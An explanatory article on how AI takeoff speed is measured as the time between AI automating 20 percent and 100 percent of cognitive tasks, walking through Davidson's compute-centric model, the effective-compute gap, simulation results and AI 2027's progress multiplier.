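# Measuring AI takeoff by the time between partial and full automation

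## Timing takeoff between two capability milestones

In AI forecasting, *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from partly automating human work to fully automating it or far exceeding it. The research group AI Impacts describes it more loosely, as AI's passage from "a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one". In the full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson argued that a short takeoff leaves less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but do not yet threaten anyone, and less time for warning signs to reach governments. It also makes it more likely that one company or state ends up far ahead.

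One way to measure the length of takeoff is to choose two levels of AI capability and count the calendar time between them, called the milestone interval. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The forecast behind AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, starts from a superhuman coder and ends at superintelligence.

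### A start, an end and a unit

"Fast" and "slow" takeoff mean little without a specified measure. Barnett (2020) collected about a dozen definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, after finding that people who argued for one speed or the other often meant quite different things. Two of the older measures still shape how people discuss takeoff. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and called takeoff fast if this took minutes to days and slow if it took decades or centuries. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

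The same events can count as slow on one measure and fast on another. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but makes up a tiny part of the economy until shortly before it dominates. Total output in that world barely changes and then leaps, which fails Christiano's test for slowness. Many writers have also used "slow" to mean "smooth". Scott Alexander (2023), in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compares smooth progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden drops at the scale of a millimetre but is still too steep to ski down safely.

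Vague milestones make takeoff speeds hard to compare, even when everyone measures in years. Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, points out that the people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soonest tend to have a milder version of it in mind, which makes the stretch from "AGI" to radical superintelligence look longer. Two forecasters could agree on the date of every future system and still report different takeoff speeds because one of them started counting from a weaker system. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) at one point misdescribes Davidson's model as timing the passage from human-level to substantially superhuman AI. That is close to Bostrom's interval, which begins roughly where Davidson's main interval ends.

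A milestone can also concern either what AI is able to do or how it has changed the world. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls these capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff, and either can be faster than the other. Regulation might keep very capable AI out of most workplaces for decades. Or the delay between building a system and using it might shrink as systems improve, so that impact grows faster than capability. Davidson put more trust in forecasts of capability, since forecasting impact requires all the same assumptions plus others about equipment, regulation and the work of fitting AI into firms. Capability is harder to measure, however, because nobody has a direct gauge of the share of the world's cognitive tasks that AI could perform, while statisticians already measure economic output.

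### The general form

Let *x* stand for the level of AI capability and *v*(*x*) for the speed at which capability is growing when it stands at *x*. A small step *dx* then takes *dx*/*v*(*x*) of calendar time. Adding up all the steps from a start milestone A to an end milestone B gives the milestone interval *T*:

*T* = ∫ *dx* / *v*(*x*), taken from *x* = A to *x* = B

The time between two milestones depends on the distance between them and the speed of progress at every point along the way. If the speed is constant, the time is the distance divided by the speed. Distances in this field are usually measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so four OOMs are a factor of 10,000. Crossing a gap of four OOMs at a steady one OOM a year takes four years.

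Suppose instead that progress runs at half an OOM a year over the first two OOMs and at two OOMs a year over the last two. The first half of the distance takes four years and the second half takes one, so the interval is five years. Using the average of the two speeds, 1.25 OOMs a year, would give 3.2 years, which is too short because most of the time passes in the slow stretch. Shifting a milestone can therefore change the interval far more than it changes the distance. Starting two OOMs later in this example would halve the distance but cut the interval from five years to one.

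In principle, the unit for *x* does not affect *T*, because changing the unit changes the distance and the speed together. But a forecaster has to estimate both, and so needs a unit for which there is some evidence. Davidson chose effective compute, while the AI 2027 forecast uses the time human researchers would need without AI.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so it counts gains from either source equally. If a developer uses 10 times as many operations in a training run, and the algorithms have become 10 times as efficient, effective compute has grown 100-fold, or by two orders of magnitude (OOMs).

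Davidson splits the quantity once more, because a developer can get more computing power either by spending more money or by buying better chips:

effective compute in the largest training run = algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

The three factors multiply, so their growth rates in OOMs add. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give rough figures for the decade before the report. Spending contributed about 0.5 OOMs a year, cheaper computing about 0.1 and better algorithms about 0.4, for a total of about one OOM a year. The steady speed in the four-year example therefore roughly matches the recent pace when Davidson was writing. Sarma and colleagues report that the physical compute in frontier training runs has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. That is 0.6 to 0.8 OOMs a year, equal to or slightly above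 the slides' combined figure of about 0.6 for spending and cheaper computing.

Half of that past speed came from growth in spending, which cannot continue at the same rate once budgets and the world's supply of AI chips run short. So *v* would change during a takeoff even if AI contributed nothing to research.

This measure rests on Davidson's strong assumption that some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that later algorithms only reduce that amount. If full automation depends on an invention that no amount of compute could replace, the gap can't be measured in OOMs. The framework also doesn't treat training data as a separate input. And because effective compute is an input to a model, a forecaster still has to judge how much of it each milestone requires. Davidson calls the ratio between the two requirements the "effective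 FLOP gap" (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). A plainer name is "effective-compute gap".

### From a date to an interval

Davidson built the framework on an earlier forecast with a single milestone. In 2020 Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, drafted a report on "biological anchors". Cotra used comparisons with biological systems and trends in machine learning to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Cotra then projected when growing training runs would reach that requirement, which gave a probability distribution over dates with a median around 2050. The forecast did not estimate how long the world would have AI that fell somewhat short of that milestone.

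The *Takeoff speeds report* gets an interval by adding a second requirement, for some weaker AI, and estimating how long training runs take to grow from one to the other. In its worked example, the weaker system needs 10^30 operations with 2020 algorithms and AGI needs 10^36, a gap of six orders of magnitude. Spending grows at 30 percent a year, while operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow at 40 percent. These rates compound continuously, so they add up to 110 percent, a little under half an order of magnitude a year. Crossing the gap takes about 13 years.

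An error in the requirements affects the two kinds of forecast differently. If both figures in the example are 100 times too high, AGI arrives about four years earlier than predicted, because training runs have to grow by two fewer OOMs. The interval is still 13 years if the speed is the same, since it depends only on the ratio of the two requirements. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about the date of AGI and right about the length of takeoff, or the other way round.

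The two questions are partly linked, though. If AI has not yet reached the start milestone, the gap must be smaller than the distance from today's largest training run to the end milestone, so anyone who thinks AGI is close must also think the gap is small. Davidson also found that, with the requirement for AGI held fixed, a wider gap lengthens takeoff but brings AGI sooner, because useful AI appears earlier and speeds up the research that leads to AGI.

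### How AI changes the speed

The measurement starts at partial automation because of that feedback. AI that does some of the work of AI research raises *v* well before it can do all of that work. Measuring only from full automation would leave out this acceleration, while starting earlier but assuming that progress continues at its past speed would overestimate the interval.

A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how much partial automation shortens the gap. Suppose AI has taken over a fraction *f* of research tasks and keeps pace on them. Human researchers can then focus on the rest, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), so it doubles when AI does half the tasks. If *f* rises evenly from 20 percent to 100 percent across the gap, each step takes (1 − *f*) of the time it would have taken without AI. The average of (1 − *f*) is 0.4, so the gap shrinks 2.5-fold. Davidson's much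 more detailed simulations also gave a reduction of about 2.5-fold, but the agreement is partly luck. The simple calculation ignores the growing difficulty of research and the limited compute for experiments, which both slow progress. It also ignores that a company could run far more AI workers than it ever had human ones, which speeds progress up.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, the part of AI 2027 that covers this period, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) measure the feedback with an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. If one week of work with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. Because AI researchers can hardly do their jobs without any contact with AI, the human-only team may use it in what Kokotajlo and Lifland call a static role, for instance to generate training data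 or as the subject of an experiment. The team may not use AI to think up, prioritize or carry out experiments.

The multiplier applies to software alone, with compute held nearly constant, so growth in effective compute speeds up by less than the multiplier. The past rates in Davidson's slides are 0.4 OOMs a year from algorithms and 0.6 from compute. A multiplier of 5 raises the algorithmic rate to 2.0 and leaves the compute rate at 0.6. Effective compute then grows by 2.6 OOMs a year, which is 2.6 times the old rate.

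With this multiplier, the distance between two milestones can be measured in human-only time, which is how long researchers without AI help would need to get from one to the next. In the general form, *x* is then years of unaided human work and *v* is the multiplier. Ten years of human-only work takes two years at a constant multiplier of 5. If the multiplier instead rises from 5 to 20 along the way, growing by the same ratio for each equal amount of work, the same work takes about 1.1 years. Most of that time is again spent on the early part of the work, while the multiplier is still low.

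With human-only time, a forecaster doesn't have to translate a milestone into a quantity of compute, but does have to guess how long research would take if people who already had a very capable AI continued without its help. Kokotajlo and Lifland also acknowledge that AI may eventually make discoveries that unaided humans never would, and write that they are not sure how to handle this case. The human-only time to such a discovery is infinite, and so is the multiplier, even though the calendar time might be a few months.

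## 2023: From 20 percent to 100 percent of cognitive tasks

To time takeoff, Davidson needed a scale that could rank everything from the AI of 2022 to AI that could replace all human thinking at work. Each benchmark covers too narrow a skill for this, but economists who model automation already had a broader measure. They divide work into tasks and track the share that machines perform. Davidson's simulation draws on growth models of this kind, including one by Aghion, Jones and Jones, as the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains. Most of the words in "readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks" have a special meaning.

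### Tasks and their weights

The *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any part of a workflow that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This includes nearly all office work and much manual work. A plumber performs cognitive tasks when inspecting a leak, choosing a repair and deciding from second to second what to do next. The definition excludes only the physical movements. Proofreading a document consists of many small tasks, and Davidson counts tasks at the lowest level, so that AI either can or cannot do each one.

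Some tasks matter far more to the economy than others, so Davidson weights each one by what people earned while doing it in 2020:

weight of a task = pay that people earn while doing the task ÷ all pay

The top line of the formula adds up each person's hours on the task multiplied by their hourly wage. (One footnote in the report uses 2021 instead, and a post announcing the draft uses 2022, but pay patterns change little in two years.) More precisely, a task has a weight of 0.03 if doing 1 percent more of it would raise economic output by 0.03 percent. This matches the formula when employers divide labour efficiently between tasks.

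Imagine an economy that pays $1 billion a year for 40 million hours of cognitive work, an average of $25 an hour. AI can readily do four kinds of task in it:

| Kind of task | Hours a year | Hourly pay | Total pay | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' questions | 2.5 million | $20 | $50 million | 5% |
| Drafting routine documents | 2 million | $30 | $60 million | 6% |
| Writing and testing code | 1 million | $60 | $60 million | 6% |
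| Keeping accounts | 1.2 million | $25 | $30 million | 3% |
| All four | 6.7 million | about $30 | $200 million | 20% |

This AI has reached the start milestone, although the four kinds of task fill only 17 percent of working hours. People spend half as long on coding as on drafting, but coding pays twice as much per hour, so the two count equally.

Scott Alexander's popular summary described the starting point as AI that can do "20% of all human jobs (weighted by economic value)", which is a much harder threshold to reach than 20 percent of tasks. If every worker in the example earned a fifth of their pay from the four kinds of task, AI could do 20 percent of the tasks without being able to take over a single job. Conversely, AI that could do everything in a fifth of all jobs could probably do well over 20 percent of tasks, since most other jobs also involve reading, writing and calculating.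 Real occupations look more like the first case. Davidson cites a 2018 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that machine learning could automate some tasks in most occupations but all the tasks in very few. Anyone who waits until a fifth of jobs can be automated will therefore start measuring too late and underestimate the length of the takeoff.

Davidson calls the choice of 20 percent "fairly arbitrary". A start at 5 percent would be too low, because one or two isolated successes such as self-driving vehicles could account for it, and by 50 percent AI might already be transforming the world. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half goes to labour, so AI at 20 percent could add something like $10 trillion a year, a fifth of labour's share. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), GATE, a later model from the research institute Epoch AI, also uses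 the gap between 20 and 100 percent.

### What AI could do and what it is doing

AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would profit from doing the engineering and reorganising the work so that AI can take it over, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. If a hospital would need three years to put its records into usable form, AI cannot readily do the tasks that depend on them. AI can readily do a law firm's contract checks if the firm could profitably hand them over within six months, even if the partners refuse and a person still does them.

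Davidson also distinguishes performing a task from automating it. AI can perform a task once a capable enough system exists. Full automation also requires enough computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone who does the task. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. In the simulations, this second requirement rarely delays automation, because the computers that train a very capable system can run a great many copies of it.

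The definition leaves out the cost of running the AI. Davidson reasons that computing is already cheap enough, because a chip that rents for $1 an hour does about 10^14 operations a second and a common estimate for the human brain is 10^15. Matching a brain would therefore cost about $10 an hour. That figure could be too low if demand raises chip prices, or if the first systems able to do a task are very expensive to run.

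Davidson estimated that the AI of the time could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks, because the industry's yearly revenue was $10 billion to $100 billion, while 1 percent of the world's pay is about $500 billion. He was inferring capability from adoption, although the definition separates the two. The inference is somewhat reasonable, since firms have a reason to adopt anything that would pay off within a year. But when AI improves quickly, it can do much more than firms are using it for, and revenue then understates the share of tasks it could automate.

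Because of the same delay, Davidson expects the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year and AI that could kill everyone to be many years shorter than the model predicts. He thinks the dangerous AI could even come first.

### A basket of tasks from 2020

The weights have to stay fixed at their 2020 values because automation changes what people are paid to do. When machines make a task cheap, its share of the economy tends to shrink, as happened with farming, while work that is hard to automate, such as healthcare and teaching, takes a larger share. If the weights followed current pay, AI could take over one task after another and still score close to zero, because people would be earning their living from the remaining tasks.

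The drawback is that work nobody did in 2020 has no weight. If by 2035 a tenth of all pay goes to people doing a new kind of work that AI cannot do, AI could perform the entire 2020 basket and still be unable to do a tenth of the economy's paid work. Davidson accepts that this objection has some force. One reply in the report is that an apparently new task is often a new use for an old one. If the new work is mostly management, for example, and AI still cannot manage, then AI cannot perform the entire 2020 basket either. Davidson suggests adding work that really is new to the requirements for AGI, meaning AI that can readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks. That is sensible, but it means the end milestone no longer rests on a fixed basket.

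Automating one task can also make related tasks easier to automate. For instance, once orders reach a warehouse in a standard digital form, the AI that schedules deliveries needs less skill. How capable AI must be to do the later tasks therefore depends on how long AI has been doing the earlier ones. Davidson leaves this out of the model and expects that including it would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely.

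Machines have already taken over most of the work that people did a few centuries ago, so a large share of automated tasks is not unusual in itself. In economic models, automating 90 percent of tasks multiplies output per person at least tenfold. Davidson points out that this might mean growth of only about 1 percent a year if it happened over 300 years, but it would mean more than 20 percent if it happened over ten.

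### The 10,000-fold gap

Davidson's best guess is that AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI that can readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks. With 2020 algorithms, the weaker system would need 10^32 operations and AGI would need 10^36. This is a gap of four orders of magnitude, but anything from one to eight seemed plausible. Better algorithms alone increased effective compute about tenfold between 2022 and 2024, according to the *Takeoff speeds update*.

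Nobody had trained either of the two systems, so nobody could measure the gap directly. The *Takeoff speeds report* instead weighs eight considerations on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Consideration | Suggested gap in OOMs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for AGI | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Weakness of AI in 2022 | Lowers the limit | 3 |
| Delay before feedback in training | More than 5 | 2 |
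| Differences between domains | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Progress within one domain | About 5 | 3 |
| Brain size across species | About 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Brain size among humans | 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The largest known training run in mid-2022, for Google's language model PaLM, used about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is a fairly solid estimate. The figure of 10^36 for AGI is a judgement based on Cotra's biological comparisons, with a factor of ten added because AGI is probably harder than the transformative AI Cotra considered. The two figures are 11.5 OOMs apart, and the gap between AI that can do 20 percent of tasks and AGI has to fit within that range. Davidson also judged, partly from trying out the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, that even a 300-fold larger training run would not produce AI that could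 do 20 percent of tasks, which leaves at most nine OOMs for the gap.

A rough extrapolation from revenue gives a tighter limit. The value that AI added seemed to double about every two years, while training runs grew about tenfold in the same period. If AI could do 1 percent of tasks in 2022, it would need a little over four more doublings to reach 20 percent, which implies about four more orders of magnitude of compute. Davidson did not know how reliable the revenue figures were.

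Some skills give a learner feedback within seconds, while others, such as running a long project, may give none for months. Training takes more compute when each lesson takes longer. A month is about five orders of magnitude longer than ten seconds. This figure is calculated from assumed durations, and Davidson gave it little weight, partly because the usefulness of the underlying concept is disputed.

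A wide gap is most plausible if AI is much better at some things than at others. AI has an advantage where training data is plentiful, memory helps or answers are easy to check, and those strengths alone may let it do 20 percent of tasks. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated language models' measured scores on a range of benchmarks and projected that passing 90 percent on the last benchmark would take four or five orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute than on the first. Davidson reduced the figure to three OOMs, mainly to allow for more efficient ways of scaling up models. He then used his judgement to add two OOMs because economic work is more varied than a set of language tests, which brought his estimate to five.

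Two existing systems also suggest a wide spread in training requirements. AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the video game StarCraft II, was about the same size as OpenAI's first GPT model but took some 20,000 times as much compute to train, or about four orders of magnitude more. If some jobs need AlphaStar's kind of trial-and-error training and others need only a language model, their training requirements could differ by at least that much.

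**Progress within one domain.** GPT-3 used about 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than GPT-2. Davidson's "extremely rough sense" was that two more jumps of that size would take AI from 20 percent of language tasks to all of them, for a total of five OOMs, or four with more efficient scaling. The board game Go allows a firmer comparison because human players have ratings. An intermediate amateur is about 2,800 Elo points below the world's best player, and each doubling of training compute raised the rating of DeepMind's AlphaGo by 300 to 700 points. Crossing the human range would then take four to nine doublings, or one to three OOMs. This estimate covers only one game, and Davidson treated it as an underestimate for the whole economy.

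**Brain size.** The largest study Davidson consulted, with 13,608 participants, found a correlation of 0.25 between brain volume and intelligence. If bigger brains cause higher scores, a 10 percent larger brain adds about four IQ points. Davidson settled on 4.5 after looking at two other studies. Enlarging a brain tenfold takes about 24 steps of 10 percent, which would add about 110 points, enough to raise an IQ from 45 to 155. A tenfold larger AI model takes about 100 times as much compute to train, so the implied gap is two OOMs. The correlation was measured, but the rest of the estimate assumes that it holds far outside the range of actual brain sizes and that AI models improve with size as brains do.

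Comparisons between species are even rougher. Human brains have about three times the computing power of chimpanzee brains, which suggests a gap of one or two orders of magnitude (OOMs) if the difference in ability is wide enough to represent the whole range from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks. Comparing humans with rats gives four to six OOMs, on the generous assumption that evolution could have bred rats to do 20 percent of human work.

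The estimates based on brains all treat intelligence as a single scale. But a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do in their head. AI with a few such strengths might be able to perform 20 percent of tasks long before it had anything like general intelligence, so the gap between 20 and 100 percent is probably wider than these comparisons imply.

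**Automating part of a job.** Finally, the gap could be narrow because fitting AI into the middle of a human workflow may take so much effort that firms gain little until AI can do nearly the whole job. A toy example in the *Takeoff speeds report*, with invented numbers, shows how this could happen. An economy has 100 small tasks, each job requires 90 of them, and AI is of no practical use in a job until it can do 80 of those 90. If AI learns the tasks in random order, it becomes useful in a typical job only when it has learned about 89 of the 100, and by then it is close to doing everything.

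Davidson used a weighted average to arrive at four orders of magnitude, before accounting for how hard AGI might be. If AGI needs only 10^30 operations, the best guess falls to two or three orders of magnitude, because that requirement is so close to what the AI of 2022 used. If AGI needs 10^38 or more, the best guess rises to five or six. The 10,000-fold figure therefore depends heavily on a very uncertain estimate of what AGI requires.

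### From 20 to 100 percent

The simulation also needs a compute requirement for every share of tasks between 20 and 100 percent, to calculate how much AI helps with research along the way. Davidson derives these from the size of the gap, using a method the report calls "pretty hacky". Each additional OOM of compute adds more tasks than the one before, and going from about 1 to 20 percent takes half as many OOMs as going from 20 to 100 percent. In the central case, AI can do about 1 percent of tasks at 10^30 operations, 20 percent at 10^32 and all of them at 10^36. Halfway across the gap, at 10^34, it can do less than 60 percent, because the last two OOMs add more tasks than the first two.

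Some evidence supports the accelerating shape, since earlier tenfold increases in compute seemed to unlock very little paid work. Halving the distance from 1 to 20 percent is mostly a convenience. Davidson thought this stretch would take at least as much additional scaling as getting from 20 to 100 percent. But if AGI needs 10^30 operations and both stretches are four orders of magnitude, AI would have reached 1 percent of tasks at 10^22 operations, far below what PaLM used, and the AI of 2022 should have been able to add much more than $500 billion a year to the economy. Shortening the lower stretch largely removes this conflict with what AI could do in 2022. Davidson expected the exact shape of the curve to matter less than the size of the gap.

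### Other start and end points

The same simulation can be used to measure takeoff in several other ways. One is to apply the 20 and 100 percent thresholds only to research on AI software and hardware, weighting each task by how much it contributes to research output. Davidson assumes this work is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. AI that can do 20 percent of all cognitive tasks might therefore already do 40 percent of research tasks, so takeoff starts earlier when measured by research. For the same course of events, Davidson's median estimate is five years measured by research and three measured across the whole economy.

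Another measure replaces the basket of tasks with cognitive output. The *Takeoff speeds report* defines this as the number of remote human workers needed to produce the same value without new AI. If people and AI together make as much progress in a month as 1,000 people would alone, their output is 1,000 workers. Takeoff can then be measured from when AI doubles this output to when it multiplies it by ten. It can also be measured from the 20 percent point to when the world could run 10 billion AGIs. In the simulations, that usually happens less than two years after someone trains the first AGI.

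Davidson also uses two measures based on economic growth. The first is the time it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5 percent to 20 percent. The second compares how long successive doublings of output take. If output doubles in 24 years, then in eight, then in two, then in one, the last three doublings are three, four and two times as fast as the ones before them. Davidson calls a ratio of four or more fast and a ratio of two or less slow. The second measure needs no start or end milestone, but ratios are harder to picture than a number of years, and AI may exist long before its effects appear in growth.

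None of these intervals corresponds exactly to the period that matters most for safety. One candidate for that period is the time from AI that blatantly seeks power to AI that would cause an existential catastrophe if its goals were wrong. The model cannot estimate its length directly, because neither milestone has a known place on the scale of tasks. Davidson guesses that AI would have to perform more than 70 percent of cognitive tasks before it could threaten humanity in this way. Arguing for a fast takeoff, Davidson also suggests that AI capable of giving clear warnings would probably come after the 20 percent mark, and AI capable of killing everyone before the 100 percent mark. The time to react to warnings could then be much shorter than the time from 20 to 100 percent.

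The step from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI that very significantly surpasses humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, comes after the main interval. Davidson's best guess is that it takes less than a year, mainly because AGI would add so many researchers. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, 20,000 people double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so one doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI arrives, the easier discoveries are gone and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But if AGI took 10^32 operations to train over four months, a tenth of that computing power could run about 100 million AGIs. If each was as productive as a human researcher, they would do that work in about two weeks, though Davidson gives the figure as roughly a month.

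That calculation assumes that 100 million researchers can divide up the work without getting in each other's way or running short of computers for experiments. Davidson acknowledges that experiments, months-long training runs and the growing difficulty of software research could all slow progress, but still expects the step to take less than a year. However, he gives no figure like the 10,000-fold gap for this step, because he does not say how much effective compute superintelligence would require. One doubling a month would make the software about 4,000 times as efficient after a year, but whether that is enough depends on how much more capable superintelligence is than AGI.

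## 2023–2025: Turning the effective-compute gap into years

A gap of four orders of magnitude (OOMs) corresponds to no particular number of years until someone estimates how fast effective compute will grow. Davidson built up that estimate in stages, and the answer moved a good deal along the way:

| What the calculation includes | Years from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Human effort only, in a simple calculation | 8 |
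| Human effort only, in a full simulation | 12 |
| AI labour as well | 5 |
| Uncertainty about the inputs | 4 |
| The chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work | 3 |

The last two figures are medians over many runs. AI labour makes by far the largest difference.

### Spending, chips and algorithms

In the simple calculation, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, partly because developers devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to a single run. Once that share can't rise any further, growth falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year. Growth averages 0.5 OOMs a year, so four OOMs take eight years. Davidson compares this to a world in which companies only ever use their AI for demonstrations.

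The full simulation, called the Full Takeoff Model, replaces these growth rates with a simulated economy. Epoch AI wrote the program, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can rerun it with different assumptions. Investment accelerates once AI can do 6 percent of cognitive tasks, which would be worth about $3 trillion a year. Davidson calls this moment "wake-up". Even then, one training run can use at most a tenth of the world's computing power. A developer who was using 0.1 percent at wake-up could scale up 100-fold, or two OOMs, without waiting for new chip factories. After that, growth has to come from more chips, better chips or better algorithms.

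Two rules govern progress in algorithms. Leaving out constants, they are:

research added each year = (research effort that year)^0.7

efficiency of algorithms = (all research so far)^1.25

The exponent of 0.7 is called the parallelization penalty. Twice as many researchers get only about 1.6 times as much done, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent of 1.25 means doubling the accumulated research makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient. But the total gets harder to double as it grows. Each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.7 times as much research as the one before, so a workforce of constant size would make slower and slower progress. Chip research follows rules of the same form, and a new chip design also takes a year to reach production. With these and other frictions, human researchers alone take 12 years to cross the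 gap.

### Adding AI labour

Once a training run is large enough for AI to do a task, the simulation works out how much of that task AI can take on:

AI workers = computing power available to run them ÷ computing power each one needs

Davidson's best guess is that running an AGI takes about 1.7 × 10^16 operations a second, so computers that perform 10^22 operations a second could run about 600,000 AGIs. In the simulation, using more computing power to run an AI can also make up for less training, because a weaker system may manage a hard task by working on it for longer or making many attempts.

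AI workers can't make up for missing work on tasks that only people can do. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, three production functions represent this limit, one each for goods and services, chip research and software research. They are of a type that economists call CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution". With equipment left out and all tasks equally important, the function for research is:

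output = [average over all tasks of (work done on the task)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Davidson's best guess for research is −0.5. At that value, if AI does unlimited work on a share *f* of the tasks and people divide their work among the rest, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*)^3. Unlimited AI labour would nearly double research output if it covered 20 percent of tasks, and multiply it by eight if it covered half. If AI does only as much work on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs, the factor is 1/(1 − *f*), which is 1.25 for 20 percent of tasks and 2 for half.

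Davidson's estimates for the start of takeoff are nearer the lower figures. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post announcing the draft report, Davidson guesses that AI will by then have automated 20 to 40 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research and will speed up the research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. Economic output is limited even more tightly, since according to the *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold if buildings, machines and technology were held fixed.

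Better chips and algorithms allow a larger training run, which lets AI do more tasks. That automation speeds up research and raises economic output, part of which pays for more chips.

### One run across the gap

A simplified version of Davidson's best-guess run shows how the five years are spread across the gap. It assumes that people alone would cross the gap at a steady pace in 12 years, and that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction of tasks it has taken over. In the program, the 50 percent mark is at about 10^33.7 operations, a little less than halfway across.

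| Share of tasks AI can do | Effective compute (operations) | Speed-up from AI | Years since the 20 percent mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10^32 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 75% | 10^34.9 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 10^36 | No limit | 5.1 |

Two-thirds of the time passes before AI can do half the tasks, and the last quarter of the tasks takes about five months. The total is close to the five years in Davidson's simulation, although the shortcut leaves out the changing pace of investment and doesn't count chips or AI workers. The shortcut probably exaggerates the speed at the end, because progress in the formula becomes infinitely fast as the last human tasks disappear.

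The original settings on Epoch's website put the 20 percent mark in about 2036 and full automation in about 2040, slightly closer together than in Davidson's account.

### From five years to three

No single run reflects how uncertain the inputs are, so Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from Davidson's ranges. This is known as a Monte Carlo analysis. The results below cover only the runs that reach full automation by 2100:

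| Percentile | Simulated years, all cognitive tasks | Simulated years, AI research tasks | Davidson's own estimate, all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 |

The median interval fell from five years to about three for two reasons. Excluding draws in which the gap was too wide for the AGI requirement reduced the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and the median interval to about four years. Accounting for the chance that AI research is much easier to automate than other work removed roughly another year.

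Davidson's own estimate has the same median and a wider spread. It allows for sudden jumps in capability, which could make takeoff shorter, and for delays in training and deploying AI, which could make it longer. The simulation assumes that AI starts work as soon as it is trained. The simulated median also depends on the version of the model. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 3.6 years instead of 2.9.

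The size of the gap probably matters most. Widening it from four orders of magnitude to seven, by making AGI 1,000 times harder to train, lengthens the best-guess interval to about 8.6 years. The compute that AGI requires matters almost as much, because it limits the size of the gap and affects how fast developers can cross it. If AGI is easy to train, the largest training run will still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts, so developers can cross much of the gap by using more chips. Most simulated takeoffs shorter than a year happen this way or because AI has already automated much of AI research.

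Davidson's odds of a short takeoff depend heavily on this requirement. With a median requirement of 10^36 operations, the post announcing the draft gives a 25 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 50 percent chance that it lasts less than three. With a median of 10^31, the chances rise to 40 and 70 percent. Davidson also found it hard to make the simulated takeoff last more than ten years unless AGI needed at least 10^38 operations. It is less clear which other inputs matter most, because Epoch calls its own analysis of their importance "superficial".

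### What happens when the gap widens

If the requirement for AGI is held fixed, a wider gap lengthens takeoff but brings full automation sooner, because AI starts helping with research earlier. The shortcut from the previous run gives a rough estimate of the effect. Widening the gap from four OOMs to five moves the 20 percent mark from 10^32 to 10^31 operations, which AI reaches 3.1 years earlier. The interval from that mark to full automation grows from 5.1 to 6.3 years, so full automation arrives 1.9 years earlier. Davidson found a similar ratio in the full simulation, where shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by three.

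A critical reviewer on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, accepted that this follows from the model but doubted that we can learn much about the world from it. Whatever makes the gap wide may change other inputs too. If the hardest tasks are difficult to automate because each depends on knowledge that only people have, the gap would be wide, but AI labour would also be a poorer substitute for human labour in research. The reviewer widened the gap to seven OOMs, lowered ρ from −0.5 to −1.25 and removed the option of making up for less training with more computing power at run time. Takeoff then became slower and full automation came *later*. So Davidson's result holds when only the gap changes, but evidence for a slow takeoff is not necessarily evidence that AGI will come soon.

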